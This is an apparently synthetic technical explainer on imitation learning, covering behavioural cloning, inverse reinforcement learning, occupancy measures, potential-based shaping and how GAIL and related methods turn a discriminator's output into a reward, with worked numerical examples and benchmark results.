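# Learning rewards from expert behaviour: adversarial and reinforced imitation learning

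## Why learn a reward from demonstrations, and the terms needed

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from recordings of an expert performing it. The expert can be a person, a program already trained for the task, or a stronger model. The simplest methods copy the recorded actions. Other methods use the recordings to infer a reward, a numerical score on which the expert's behaviour does well, and then train the learner to earn that reward. The best-known modern version, adversarial imitation learning, gets the reward from a classifier that learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's.

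A person can demonstrate highway driving in a couple of minutes, but it is hard to write a score for how well someone drives. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) lists some of the things a driver trades off, such as following distance, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and a reluctance to keep changing lanes. A hand-written score needs an exact weight for each of these, which means deciding, for example, how many metres of following distance one lane change is worth. Although Abbeel and Ng could drive, they did not believe they could confidently write down such a score. In practice, they reported, engineers tweak the weights by hand until the machine does what they want.

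### The basic terms

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to get a high score. At each time step, the system observes a state s (for a car, its lane and the position of nearby traffic) and picks an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′, and the reward function R returns a number. The rule that picks the actions is called a policy, written π, and is now usually a neural network.

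The return is the sum of the rewards along a run, with later rewards counting for less. A reward t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives in two steps adds 8.1 to the return. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from following that policy from that state onwards. An optimal policy has the highest possible expected return.

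A demonstration is a recorded sequence of the expert's states and actions. It contains no rewards.

### Copying the actions, and how errors compound

Behavioural cloning trains a policy on the recordings by supervised learning. The state is the input, the expert's action is the label, and training raises the probability that the policy gives to that label. The method needs no reward or trial and error.

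The learner's own actions determine which states it reaches next. The textbook chapter *Imitation Learning* gives the example of a racing driver who never drifts onto the grass. A policy cloned from that driver has no data on how to get back to the track. One small steering error puts the car somewhere unfamiliar, where another error is more likely, so errors compound.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) uses an earlier result by Ross and Bagnell to bound how much worse a cloned policy can do than the expert. Suppose a task lasts T steps, each step has a cost of at most 1, and the cloned policy picks the wrong action with probability ε in the states the expert visits. Then its total cost exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε, and in some problems the excess is of that order.

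*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) spells out the arithmetic behind the square. The chance that the first mistake falls on step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If the learner never recovers, it loses all T − t + 1 remaining steps. With ε = 0.001 and a task of 100 steps, the expected loss is about 4.9 steps. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises the loss to about 18.8, nearly four times as much. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the expected losses would be 0.1 and 0.2 steps.

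Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation) as a remedy. It runs the learner, has the expert label each state the learner reached with the right action, adds these labels to the training data and trains again. The excess cost then grows in proportion to T, provided that the expert could recover from any single wrong action with little added cost. The drawback is that the expert must be available throughout training.

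How far cloning falls short of the expert depends on the assumptions. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that, without extra assumptions, no algorithm can avoid a shortfall that grows with the square of the task's length, even if it can query the expert as it learns. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that cloning's shortfall grows only linearly under fairly ordinary assumptions: the expert always takes the same action in the same state, the learner uses one policy for all time steps, and training uses the logarithmic loss that practitioners already favour. The growth is quadratic again if the learner fits a separate policy to each time step, and, in the worst case, if the expert acts partly at random. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the cloned policy's shortfall, measured against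 a fixed total reward, did not grow with the task's length.

So the quadratic figure is a worst case and a poor forecast for any particular system. The drift is still a practical concern. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes it as a common reason for having a robot carry out several actions each time it consults its policy, since fewer decisions leave fewer chances to go wrong.

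### Working back to a reward

Cloning copies the expert's actions without learning the reasons for them. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) reversed the usual reinforcement learning problem. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed, optimal behaviour and finds the reward function that it maximises. This is useful because a reward can apply to states that are missing from the recordings. For example, given a penalty for leaving the road, a planner can work out how to get back onto it even though no one demonstrated that. According to Abbeel and Ng, reinforcement learning is founded on the presupposition that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

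Ng and Russell also found that many rewards fit the same behaviour, a problem the field still faces. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. To choose among these rewards, they used a heuristic that prefers the one that separates the expert's policy most sharply from the alternatives.

Abbeel and Ng showed that a learner can do as well as an expert without identifying the expert's reward. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, R(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) might record the current lane and whether the car has just hit another. A policy's feature expectations, μ(π), are the discounted sums of these features along a run, averaged over runs. The policy's expected return is then w · μ(π), so if the learner's feature expectations equal the expert's, the two have the same expected return whatever the weights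 are.

Their algorithm gets there in rounds:

1. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
2. Solve the reinforcement learning problem for those weights.
3. Compute the new policy's feature expectations, and repeat until the margin is negligible.

They tried it in a driving simulator with five styles, each demonstrated for two minutes. In the "nice" style, the demonstrator avoided collisions, and the learned weight on collisions was negative. In the "nasty" style, the demonstrator tried to hit as many cars as possible, and the learned weight on collisions was strongly positive. The demonstrator spent 11.7% of the time in collision in this style, and the learned policy spent 13.3%.

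Feature matching leaves a gap, because many different policies, or mixtures of policies, can share the same averages. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, closed it with a probabilistic model of the expert. In their model the probability of a whole path is proportional to e^(reward of the path). A path worth one unit more than another is about 2.7 times as likely, and a path worth three units more is about 20 times as likely. Two paths with equal reward are equally likely. The expert usually does well and sometimes doesn't, which suits recordings of real people far better than an assumption of perfect play. Of all the distributions over paths that match the expert's average features, this one has the highest entropy, meaning that it adds no preference the features don't call for. (In this simple form the model applies to environments without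 chance. With random transitions, Ziebart and colleagues used an approximation.)

In fitting the model, the gradient for each weight is the expert's feature count minus the model's. If real drivers cover more motorway miles than the model predicts, the weight on motorways increases, and training stops when the counts agree. Ziebart and colleagues fitted the model to over 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. On trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route driven, against 72.4% for a model that always predicted the fastest route. Ziebart's model beat another inverse reinforcement learning model by only about one percentage point.

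To subtract how often the model's driver would use the motorway, the algorithm has to work out how that driver behaves under the current weights, which is a full planning problem that must be solved again each time the weights change. Ziebart and colleagues solved it with a backward and then a forward pass through the road map, which they knew completely. Abbeel and Ng ran 30 rounds in the driving simulator, each with its own reinforcement learning problem to solve. A robot arm with continuous joint angles and unknown contact forces has no such map, and a single reinforcement learning run on it can take a long time. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, gave this inner loop as the reason that many of these algorithms needed an extremely large amount of computation.

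### Counting visits: the occupancy measure

Ho and Ermon's own approach starts from a fuller description of behaviour than a list of feature averages. The occupancy measure ρ records how often, with discounting, a policy visits each pair of state and action:

ρ(s, a) = π(a | s) × Σ γ^t P(the state at time t is s), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

For example, suppose two recorded runs have three steps each, and γ = 0.9 gives the steps weights of 1, 0.9 and 0.81. In the first run, a car drives up to a junction, drives across and drives away. In the second, it drives up, waits one step, then drives across.

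| State and action | Run 1 | Run 2 | Average (ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| approach, drive | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| junction, drive | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.855 |
| junction, wait | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| exit, drive | 0.81 | 0 | 0.405 |

If the reward is 1 for driving away from the exit and −0.2 for waiting, the average return is 0.405 × 1 − 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.315. Scoring the two runs separately (0.81 and −0.18) and averaging gives the same result. For any reward on states and actions, a policy's average return depends only on that reward and the visit counts. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same average return under every such reward, including those that are not weighted sums of a few chosen features.

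Ho and Ermon also relied on a result from Syed and colleagues that, among policies that do not change over time, each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy. They then proved that inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning, with no restriction on the reward, yields a policy whose occupancy measure equals the expert's. Exact matching is impractical with a finite set of recordings, because most pairs in a large environment never appear in them and the learner would be forbidden from ever visiting those pairs. Practical methods therefore use a softer measure of closeness.

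### Different rewards, same best behaviour

Some changes to a reward don't change the best behaviour. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified the most important kind, potential-based shaping, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. This method assigns each state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), called a potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′. They proved that a policy is optimal under the new reward if and only if it is optimal under the old one.

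In the proof, the potentials cancel along a run because each one after the first is added once and then subtracted a step later with the same discount. Only −Φ of the starting state remains, and no later action can change it.

We can check this numerically on a chain of three states, A, B and a goal that ends the run, with γ = 0.9. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 10, and every other move earns 0. We set Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 5 and Φ(goal) = 0. The last two columns give the return from making each move and then acting optimally.

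| Move | Old reward | Added term | New reward | Old return | New return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| A to B | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 | 9 |
| B back to A | 0 | −5 | −5 | 8.1 | 3.1 |
| B to goal | 10 | −5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

The rewards look different, but going forward is still best in both states by the same margins as before, 0.9 in A and 1.9 in B. Both returns from B are lower by Φ(B) = 5.

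An added reward of any other form carries no such guarantee. Suppose a designer gives the reward of 4.5 for moving from A to B but omits the penalty for going back. Shuttling between A and B forever is then worth about 23.7 from A, while heading for the goal is worth 13.5, so the optimal policy never reaches the goal. This happened in a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. An agent on a simulated bicycle was rewarded for riding towards a target but not penalised for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point.

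The theorem implies that an optimal expert acts the same under the original and shaped rewards, so recordings of the expert in that environment cannot be used to tell the two rewards apart. Watching the expert rank other policies would not help either. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) proved in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* that shaping does not change the difference in value between any two policies.

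### Copying the behaviour or recovering its purpose

Ng and Russell gave two uses for inverse reinforcement learning in their original abstract: acquiring a skill from someone who has it, and finding out what reward a natural system is optimising. Success at the first is little evidence of success at the second. Abbeel and Ng stated that their guarantee covers the policy's performance and that the algorithm may never recover the expert's true reward. In one of their five driving styles, the demonstrator kept to the middle lane and ignored all other cars, running into any in its way. The learned policy copied this closely, spending 5.4% of its time in collision, compared with the demonstrator's 6.0%. Yet the learned weight on collisions was slightly positive, although the demonstrator was meant to be indifferent to them. This did no visible harm on that highway, but a car trained afresh with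 the same weights on a road with the middle lane closed would have an incentive to hit other cars.

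## How a discriminator becomes a reward

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, trains a policy against a classifier called the discriminator. The discriminator takes a state and an action and returns D, the probability that the pair came from the expert rather than the policy. The policy earns more reward for pairs with a higher D. Ho and Ermon derived this method from inverse reinforcement learning, after finding that, with one particular penalty on the reward, inferring the reward is the same problem as training a classifier.

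### Inverse reinforcement learning as a matching problem

Ho and Ermon joined two steps: infer a reward from the expert, then train a policy on that reward. (They wrote everything in costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. The formulas below use rewards.)

The inference step looks for the reward r under which the expert does best compared with the strongest rival policy:

maximise over r: expert's return − max over π of [π's return + H(π)] − ψ(r)

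H(π) is the policy's causal entropy, a discounted sum of how random its choices are at each step. It favours policies that choose randomly unless there is a reason to prefer a particular action. ψ(r) is a regulariser, a penalty that is larger for some reward functions than for others. Without it, a flexible reward function could fit every chance detail in a small set of recordings.

A policy's return is the sum of each pair's reward times its occupancy, so both steps work on the same expression:

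L(π, r) = Σ r(s, a) × [ρ_expert(s, a) − ρ_π(s, a)] − H(π) − ψ(r)

Inverse reinforcement learning picks the reward r for which the minimum of L over policies π is largest, and reinforcement learning then picks the π that attains that minimum. Ho and Ermon proved that the order of the two choices does not matter. The reward and policy form a saddle point, where changing r alone cannot raise L and changing π alone cannot lower it. The proof relies on L being convex in the occupancy measure and concave in the reward, and on any mixture of two achievable occupancy measures also being achievable.

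Since the order does not matter, we can fix the policy first and ask how large the best r makes L. Apart from the entropy term, the answer depends only on the difference between the two occupancy measures. The two steps together therefore solve

minimise over π: ψ*(ρ_expert − ρ_π) − H(π)

where ψ*(x), the convex conjugate of ψ, is the largest value that Σ r × x − ψ(r) can take over all rewards r. The reward no longer appears. What remains is a measure of how far the learner's visits are from the expert's, and the choice of ψ decides which measure it is.

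### The reward as a price

If ψ is constant, r can take any value without penalty. Wherever the learner visits a pair less often than the expert does, r can grow without limit and make L infinite. L therefore stays finite only if the policy matches the expert's occupancy at every pair. These matching conditions are constraints, and r(s, a) is the Lagrange multiplier, or dual variable, for the constraint on the pair (s, a).

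The reward for a state-action pair acts as a dual variable. It should rise when the expert visits the pair more often than the learner does, and fall when the expert visits it less often. Ziebart's method adjusted its weights on motorways and other features in the same way. The rewards stop changing when a policy that maximises return plus entropy visits each pair as often as the expert does.

This is why the older algorithms needed a reinforcement learning run after every change of weights, to find how the policy responded to the new ones. It is also why many different rewards can fit the same expert, since a reward only has to make the policy's visits match the expert's.

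### From a regulariser to a classifier

A constant ψ requires exact matching, which is impractical with a finite set of recordings. Another option is to allow only rewards that are weighted sums of chosen features, by setting ψ to zero for those rewards and infinity for all others. This gives Abbeel and Ng's feature matching with an entropy term added. It scales to large problems, but the learner may fail to imitate the expert if the features leave out something that matters.

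Ho and Ermon wanted a regulariser that allowed almost any reward and still coped with finite data. Theirs requires every reward to be positive and charges, on average over the expert's pairs,

r − log(1 − e^(−r))

where log is the natural logarithm. The charge is 2.45 for a reward of 0.1, 1.39 for a reward of 0.69 and 3.05 for a reward of 3. Very small rewards on expert data are expensive, and so are very large ones.

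The classifier appears after a change of variable. Write the reward as r = −log(1 − D), so that D = 1 − e^(−r) lies between 0 and 1. The charge becomes r − log D. Putting it into L and leaving out the entropy gives

Σ ρ_expert × r − Σ ρ_learner × r − Σ ρ_expert × (r − log D)

The first term cancels against part of the third, and −r in the second term is log(1 − D). This leaves

Σ ρ_expert × log D + Σ ρ_learner × log(1 − D)

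This is the standard objective for training a classifier to return a high D for expert pairs and a low D for learner pairs (the cross-entropy loss with its sign reversed). Finding the best reward under this regulariser is therefore the same problem as training the best discriminator.

The best D for each pair follows from setting the derivative to zero, which gives ρ_expert / D = ρ_learner / (1 − D), or

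D = ρ_expert / (ρ_expert + ρ_learner)

*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the same formula for complete trajectories. If the expert visits a pair three times as often as the learner, the ideal D is 0.75. A classifier's raw output, before it is converted to a probability, is log(D / (1 − D)). For the ideal discriminator, this is the log-ratio ℓ = log(ρ_expert / ρ_learner). It is positive for pairs the expert visits more often, negative for pairs the learner visits more often, and zero for pairs they visit equally often.

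When both occupancy measures are rescaled to sum to 1, substituting the ideal D into the objective leaves the policy to minimise 2 × JS − log 4, where JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them. *A Generalised Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework* (2021) derives the same constant term for a closely related classifier. JS is the mean of the two distributions' Kullback-Leibler divergences from their average, where a Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average log-ratio of two probabilities. JS is zero only when the distributions are identical and never exceeds log 2, about 0.69. GAIL's full objective also includes entropy, so the policy minimises this divergence minus λH(π), where λ sets the weight on entropy.

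Other regularisers give other distance measures. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats GAIL as the Jensen-Shannon case of occupancy matching and discusses replacing that divergence with optimal transport, which compares two distributions by how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one into the other.

### The training loop

The derivation assumes an ideal discriminator and known occupancy measures. The working algorithm replaces these with two neural networks and samples, and goes round a loop:

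1. Run the current policy in the environment and record the states and actions.
2. Update the discriminator on these and on the demonstrations, raising D for the expert's pairs and lowering it for the learner's.
3. Score each of the learner's pairs with the reward −log(1 − D), and update the policy by reinforcement learning to get a higher return.
4. Throw away the learner's old data and start again with the new policy.

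Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, illustrates one round with made-up scores. The discriminator gives the expert's run 0.9 and the learner's 0.3. After a policy update, the learner's new run scores 0.7. The discriminator then trains on that run and lowers its score to 0.5. The demonstrations stay the same throughout, with no need to consult the expert again.

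Ho and Ermon took the contest from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. An image generator can adjust its output directly by following the discriminator's gradient, but a policy can't, because its actions pass through an environment with unknown dynamics. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by trying actions and observing their scores.

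It also gives the learner a reason to recover from mistakes. When the cloned racing driver drifts onto the grass, no demonstration covers that place, so D is low whichever way the car steers. But steering back leads to states on the track where D is high, and the return includes those later rewards.

The policy must change slowly, because each discriminator is trained only to tell the expert from the most recent learner. Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimisation, which limits how far the policy can move in one update. Training can still swing back and forth. *C-GAIL* (2024) adds a penalty that pulls the discriminator's output towards 0.5, and reports faster convergence with smaller swings. In *PDM* (2026), a study of legged robots, some randomness in the learner's runs kept the discriminator from overfitting, but too much noise in the actions made the reward less informative.

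In Ho and Ermon's paper, D is the probability that a pair came from the *learner*, and the policy minimises log D. Santana notes that most modern implementations reverse this and give the expert the label 1, as the formulas here do. The two versions are equivalent, but mixing them can produce the wrong reward. The reward −log D is correct with the original labels, but with the modern labels it rewards the learner for being recognisable as the learner.

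### An example with one state

Suppose there is one state and one decision. The expert goes left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2. An untrained learner picks each with probability 0.5. The ideal discriminator outputs 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5) = 0.615 for left and 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5) = 0.286 for right.

| Learner's left/right probabilities | D for left | D for right | Reward for left | Reward for right |
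|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.615 | 0.286 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.471 | 0.667 | 0.64 | 1.10 |

At first, left has the higher reward, so the learner goes left more often. If it overshoots and goes left with probability 0.9, right has the higher reward and the learner shifts back. The expert's behaviour is the same in all three rows, so the rewards change only because the learner's behaviour does. A learner fully trained against the first row's discriminator would go left every time, unlike the expert, which is another reason to use small policy steps.

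Once the learner matches the expert, both actions earn the same reward, and the discriminator contains no information about the goal. If the expert's preference were reversed, so that it went right 80% of the time, a learner that matched it would also end up with a discriminator that returns 0.5 for both actions. Only the learner's policy would still reflect the expert's preference.

For this reason, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) called GAIL's discriminator unsuitable as a reward in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and built a different discriminator to recover a reusable reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) also classes GAIL as an imitation algorithm, not a way to recover rewards.

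Real training stops short of this point, so a trained discriminator usually still reflects how the expert differs from the latest policy. The entropy term can also keep D away from 0.5. With λ = 0.1 in the example, the learner settles at about 76% left, where D is 0.513 for left and 0.454 for right. That remaining difference is just enough to offset the bonus for acting more randomly.

A discriminator output near 0.5 is weak evidence that the learner has matched the expert. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark based on a tabletop game with a peg and a ball, reports a GAIL run in which the learner played badly even though the discriminator classified only 55–60% of pairs correctly. The discriminator's loss was about 0.68, close to the 0.69 that comes from outputting 0.5 every time. Accuracy this low can mean either that the two policies are alike or that the discriminator is poor.

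### Why copying does not need the true reward

If the discriminator ends up with no idea of the goal, it may seem odd that the learner can do well at the task. The explanation is that equal visits give equal returns under any reward, and nearly equal visits give nearly equal returns. Xu, Li and Yu (2019), in *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning*, wrote out the argument. The gap in return between the learner and the expert is

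|Σ [ρ_learner(s, a) − ρ_expert(s, a)] × R(s, a)|

Replace each reward by the largest size a reward can have, R_max, and each difference by its absolute value. Neither change can make the total smaller, so

gap in return ≤ R_max × Σ |ρ_learner(s, a) − ρ_expert(s, a)|

In the left/right example, the untrained learner differs from the expert by 0.3 on each action, or 0.6 in total. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, its return is therefore within 0.6 of the expert's. A true reward of 1 for left and −1 for right reaches that limit, because the expert then averages 0.6 and the learner 0. The bound also holds if right is the good action and the expert is mostly wrong, since the calculation doesn't depend on which action is good.

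GAIL limits the summed difference indirectly, by minimising the JS divergence. For distributions that sum to 1, the summed difference is at most 2√(2 × JS). The untrained learner's JS is 0.051, so its difference is at most 0.64, close to the actual 0.6. For a long task, this bound is multiplied by 1/(1 − γ), the total weight of all the time steps. With γ = 0.99 this factor is 100, so a divergence of 0.0002 limits the gap in return to 4, on a scale where the best conceivable return is 100.

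A year later the same three researchers compared this with cloning in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020). For a given divergence, GAIL's bound grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), while their bound for cloning grows with its square. They added that this does not make GAIL better overall. The two bounds start from different errors. GAIL's assumes that training has already made the visits similar, which is the hard part, while cloning's assumes only that the actions are similar in the expert's states. Foster later showed that cloning's shortfall can also grow linearly, which narrows the contrast further.

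A learner can also match the recordings without matching the expert who made them. Xu, Li and Yu showed that choosing the discriminator's size is a trade-off. A simpler discriminator is less likely to pick up accidents of a small dataset, but if it cannot represent a difference that the true reward depends on, such as whether a car touches another, the learner can score well against it and still do badly. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies how penalising large rewards and departures from a reference policy helps when data is limited. It proves that the error in the penalised objective falls in proportion to 1/N + 1/K, for N demonstrations and K practice runs, so halving the error takes about twice the data. Earlier guarantees of similar generality, for the objective without penalties, required about four times the data to halve the error.

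GAIL also copies the expert's mistakes. *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (2019) identifies this as a weakness of the method, because suboptimal demonstrations produce a suboptimal policy. Suppose that going left earns 1, going right earns 0, and the expert accidentally goes right 20% of the time. The expert averages 0.8, while a learner that knew the true reward would always go left and average 1. GAIL's learner stays at 0.8 because the discriminator raises the reward for mistakes as soon as the learner makes fewer of them than the expert. The last row of the table shows this.

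### The 2016 experiments

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. Three were classic problems with few variables, such as balancing a pole on a cart. The others involved a two-jointed arm (Reacher) and five simulated bodies that had to move forward. The most complex was a humanoid with 376 observed quantities and 17 controls. They trained an expert for each task on its true reward and recorded demonstrations of about 50 state-action pairs each. They hid the reward from the learners and used it only to grade them. They compared GAIL with cloning and with two methods that match chosen features of the expert's behaviour.

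GAIL almost always reached at least 70% on a scale where 0% is the performance of random actions and 100% is the expert's. The scores below are average returns, so higher is better.

| Task | Demonstrations | Random | Expert | Cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4 | 14 | 3,571 | 51 | 3,614 |
| Hopper | 25 | 14 | 3,571 | 3,384 | 3,561 |
| Ant | 4 | −70 | 4,228 | 1,612 | 3,187 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 123 | 9,575 | 1,397 | 10,201 |
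| Humanoid | 240 | 123 | 9,575 | 5,661 | 10,362 |
| Reacher | 4 | −43.2 | −4.1 | −11.0 | −67.2 |
| Reacher | 18 | −43.2 | −4.1 | −4.8 | −8.3 |

On Humanoid, GAIL reached the expert's level with every amount of data tested, while cloning stayed below 60% even with 240 demonstrations. On Reacher, GAIL did worse than random actions with four demonstrations and still trailed cloning with 18. A small entropy bonus helped on Reacher, but Ho and Ermon used none on the other eight tasks (λ = 0).

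GAIL needed few demonstrations but a lot of interaction with the environment. For Humanoid, training ran for 1,500 iterations and collected 50,000 state-action pairs in each, or 75 million in all, to imitate as few as 4,000 recorded pairs. Ho and Ermon reported that training the experts on the true reward had taken a comparable amount of interaction. That amount may be acceptable in a simulator but usually isn't on a physical robot, and later variants reduced it considerably. Ho and Ermon also suggested starting from a policy trained by behavioural cloning, which requires no interaction.

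GAIL's reported advantage over cloning has held up less well. In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) trained cloned policies on several of the same tasks with 25 demonstrations each, using stronger optimisation and different kinds of model. On Walker, a walking task, their cloned policy scored 5,349 against the expert's 5,496. Ho and Ermon's had scored 1,599 against 6,717 with the same number of demonstrations. On HalfCheetah, a running task, Spencer's cloned policy slightly outscored the expert, and it fell clearly short only on Ant, where scores varied widely. The figures are only roughly comparable, since the experts differed and the demonstrations may have differed in length. Spencer's main table also omits Humanoid, where GAIL's lead was largest. Spencer and colleagues concluded that these benchmarks are too easy to show the compounding errors that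 trouble cloning on real robots. Zhou and colleagues argue from the theory that practice in the environment cannot be necessary for imitation in general, since cloning succeeds without it.

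## Converting the discriminator's score into a reward

GAIL uses −log(1 − D) as the reward, where D is the discriminator's output, but other formulas can also convert D into a reward. With an ideal discriminator, each of these rewards is a function of the log-ratio ℓ = log(ρ_expert / ρ_learner). The formula affects which differences from the expert the learner corrects first and how it behaves when it cannot match the expert exactly. It can also favour prolonging the task or cutting it short, regardless of what the expert did.

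### Four formulas

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), the method Fu, Luo and Levine built to recover a reusable reward, uses ℓ itself as the reward, which equals log D − log(1 − D). Another option is log D. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, introduced the reward −ℓ·e^ℓ and named the resulting method FAIRL. The table shows all four rewards for the left/right example when the expert goes left 80% of the time and the learner 50%, which makes ℓ 0.470 for left and −0.916 for right.

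| Reward | As a function of ℓ | Possible values | Divergence | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) (GAIL) | log(1 + e^ℓ) | above 0 | Jensen-Shannon | 0.956 | 0.336 |
| log D − log(1 − D) (AIRL) | ℓ | any | reverse KL | 0.470 | −0.916 |
| log D | −log(1 + e^(−ℓ)) | below 0 | softened reverse KL | −0.486 | −1.253 |
| FAIRL | −ℓ·e^ℓ | up to 0.368 | forward KL | −0.752 | 0.367 |

The reverse Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of −ℓ over the learner's visits, so a learner rewarded with ℓ minimises it directly. The forward KL is the average of ℓ over the expert's visits. Multiplying by e^ℓ, which equals ρ_expert / ρ_learner, turns an average over the learner's visits into one over the expert's, which gives FAIRL's formula. The divergence for log D comes from research on image generators. It compares the expert with an equal mixture of expert and learner, and *Non-saturating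 GAN training as divergence minimization* (2020) shows that it behaves much like the reverse KL.

The first three formulas all give a higher reward to left, which the learner chooses too rarely. GAIL's reward is nearly flat where ℓ is well below zero, so two actions that are both unlike the expert's get almost the same reward. It mainly encourages the learner to visit state-action pairs it visits too rarely. The reward log D is nearly flat where ℓ is well above zero, and mainly discourages the learner from visiting pairs it visits too often. AIRL's reward, ℓ, does both equally. GAIL's reward also climbs steeply as D approaches 1, which can destabilise training. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes a remedy called CREDO, which caps the reward at a fixed maximum.

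FAIRL's formula gives right a higher reward, so it pushes the learner away from the expert's favourite action. If the learner then goes left only 40% of the time, the rewards become −1.386 for left and 0.366 for right, which strengthens the push. The average reward equals minus the forward KL, but a policy update treats the rewards as fixed, although they change with the learner's visits. Once we allow for that change, the slope of the forward KL favours left (it is e^ℓ, which is 1.6 for left and 0.4 for right). FAIRL's reward does push in the correct direction for pairs the learner visits far too often, because −ℓ·e^ℓ rises with ℓ until ℓ = −1, where the expert visits a pair 37% as often as the learner does. Ghasemipour and colleagues interpret the net effect as learning from the outside in, with the learner first covering unlikely regions and then moving towards the expert's usual behaviour.

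The choice of divergence matters most when the learner cannot copy everything the expert does. Suppose expert drivers pass an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time. A learner that always passes on the left has a reverse KL of only 0.69, but its forward KL is infinite because it never passes on the right. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, recommend the reverse KL because, they argue, copying any one of the expert's options is enough for many tasks. They show that GAIL and behavioural cloning often blend the options instead, which here would mean driving into the obstacle.

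On standard benchmarks, the choice of divergence made little difference. Ghasemipour and colleagues compared cloning, AIRL and FAIRL on four simulated walking and running tasks. With four demonstrations on HalfCheetah, cloning scored −62, AIRL 8,043 and FAIRL 7,924. Since the forward and reverse KL did about equally well, they credited the advantage over cloning to matching the states the expert visits. The comparison put cloning at a disadvantage, because they kept only every twentieth step of each demonstration. Many papers do this to make the task harder, and with complete recordings cloning is competitive with GAIL, according to Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*.

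### Paid to stay or paid to leave

The link between these rewards and their divergences assumes that all episodes, or complete runs of the task, have the same length. In many tasks an episode can end early, for example because a walking robot falls over or an arm reaches its target. The learner earns nothing after that, which amounts to a reward of zero for every later step. Zero is worse than any positive reward, so if all other rewards are positive, the learner gains by putting off the end. If they are all negative, it gains by ending the episode as soon as it can.

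This bias can make a learner appear to imitate the expert. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a learner with an untrained discriminator on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. The discriminator returned 0.5 for every pair, so GAIL's formula gave a reward of 0.69 for each step. Without using any demonstrations, the learner scored about 1,000, which was roughly a third of the expert's score and higher than a cloned policy's. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) did the same with log D in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, using a small grid world where the episode ended only when the learner reached the goal. A constant reward of −0.69 per step was enough for the learner to reach the goal in every test.

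A positive reward can also make the learner worse than the expert. In an example from Kostrikov and colleagues, there are two ordinary states and a goal that ends the episode. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The learner goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The ideal discriminator compares each move's share of the expert's steps with its share of the learner's:

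| Move | Expert's share | Learner's share | D | −log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 2 back to 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 to goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.667 | 1.099 |

With γ = 0.99, the returns are

expert's path: 0.693 + 0.99 × 1.099 = 1.78

path with one loop: 0.693 + 0 + 0.980 × 0.693 + 0.970 × 1.099 = 2.44

Looping earns a higher return than the expert's path, even though the discriminator correctly gives the backward move no reward. Kostrikov and colleagues print base-10 logarithms (0.3 and 0.477), which lead to the same conclusion. The expert's path would earn more only if the reward for the move from 1 to 2 were less than 0.022.

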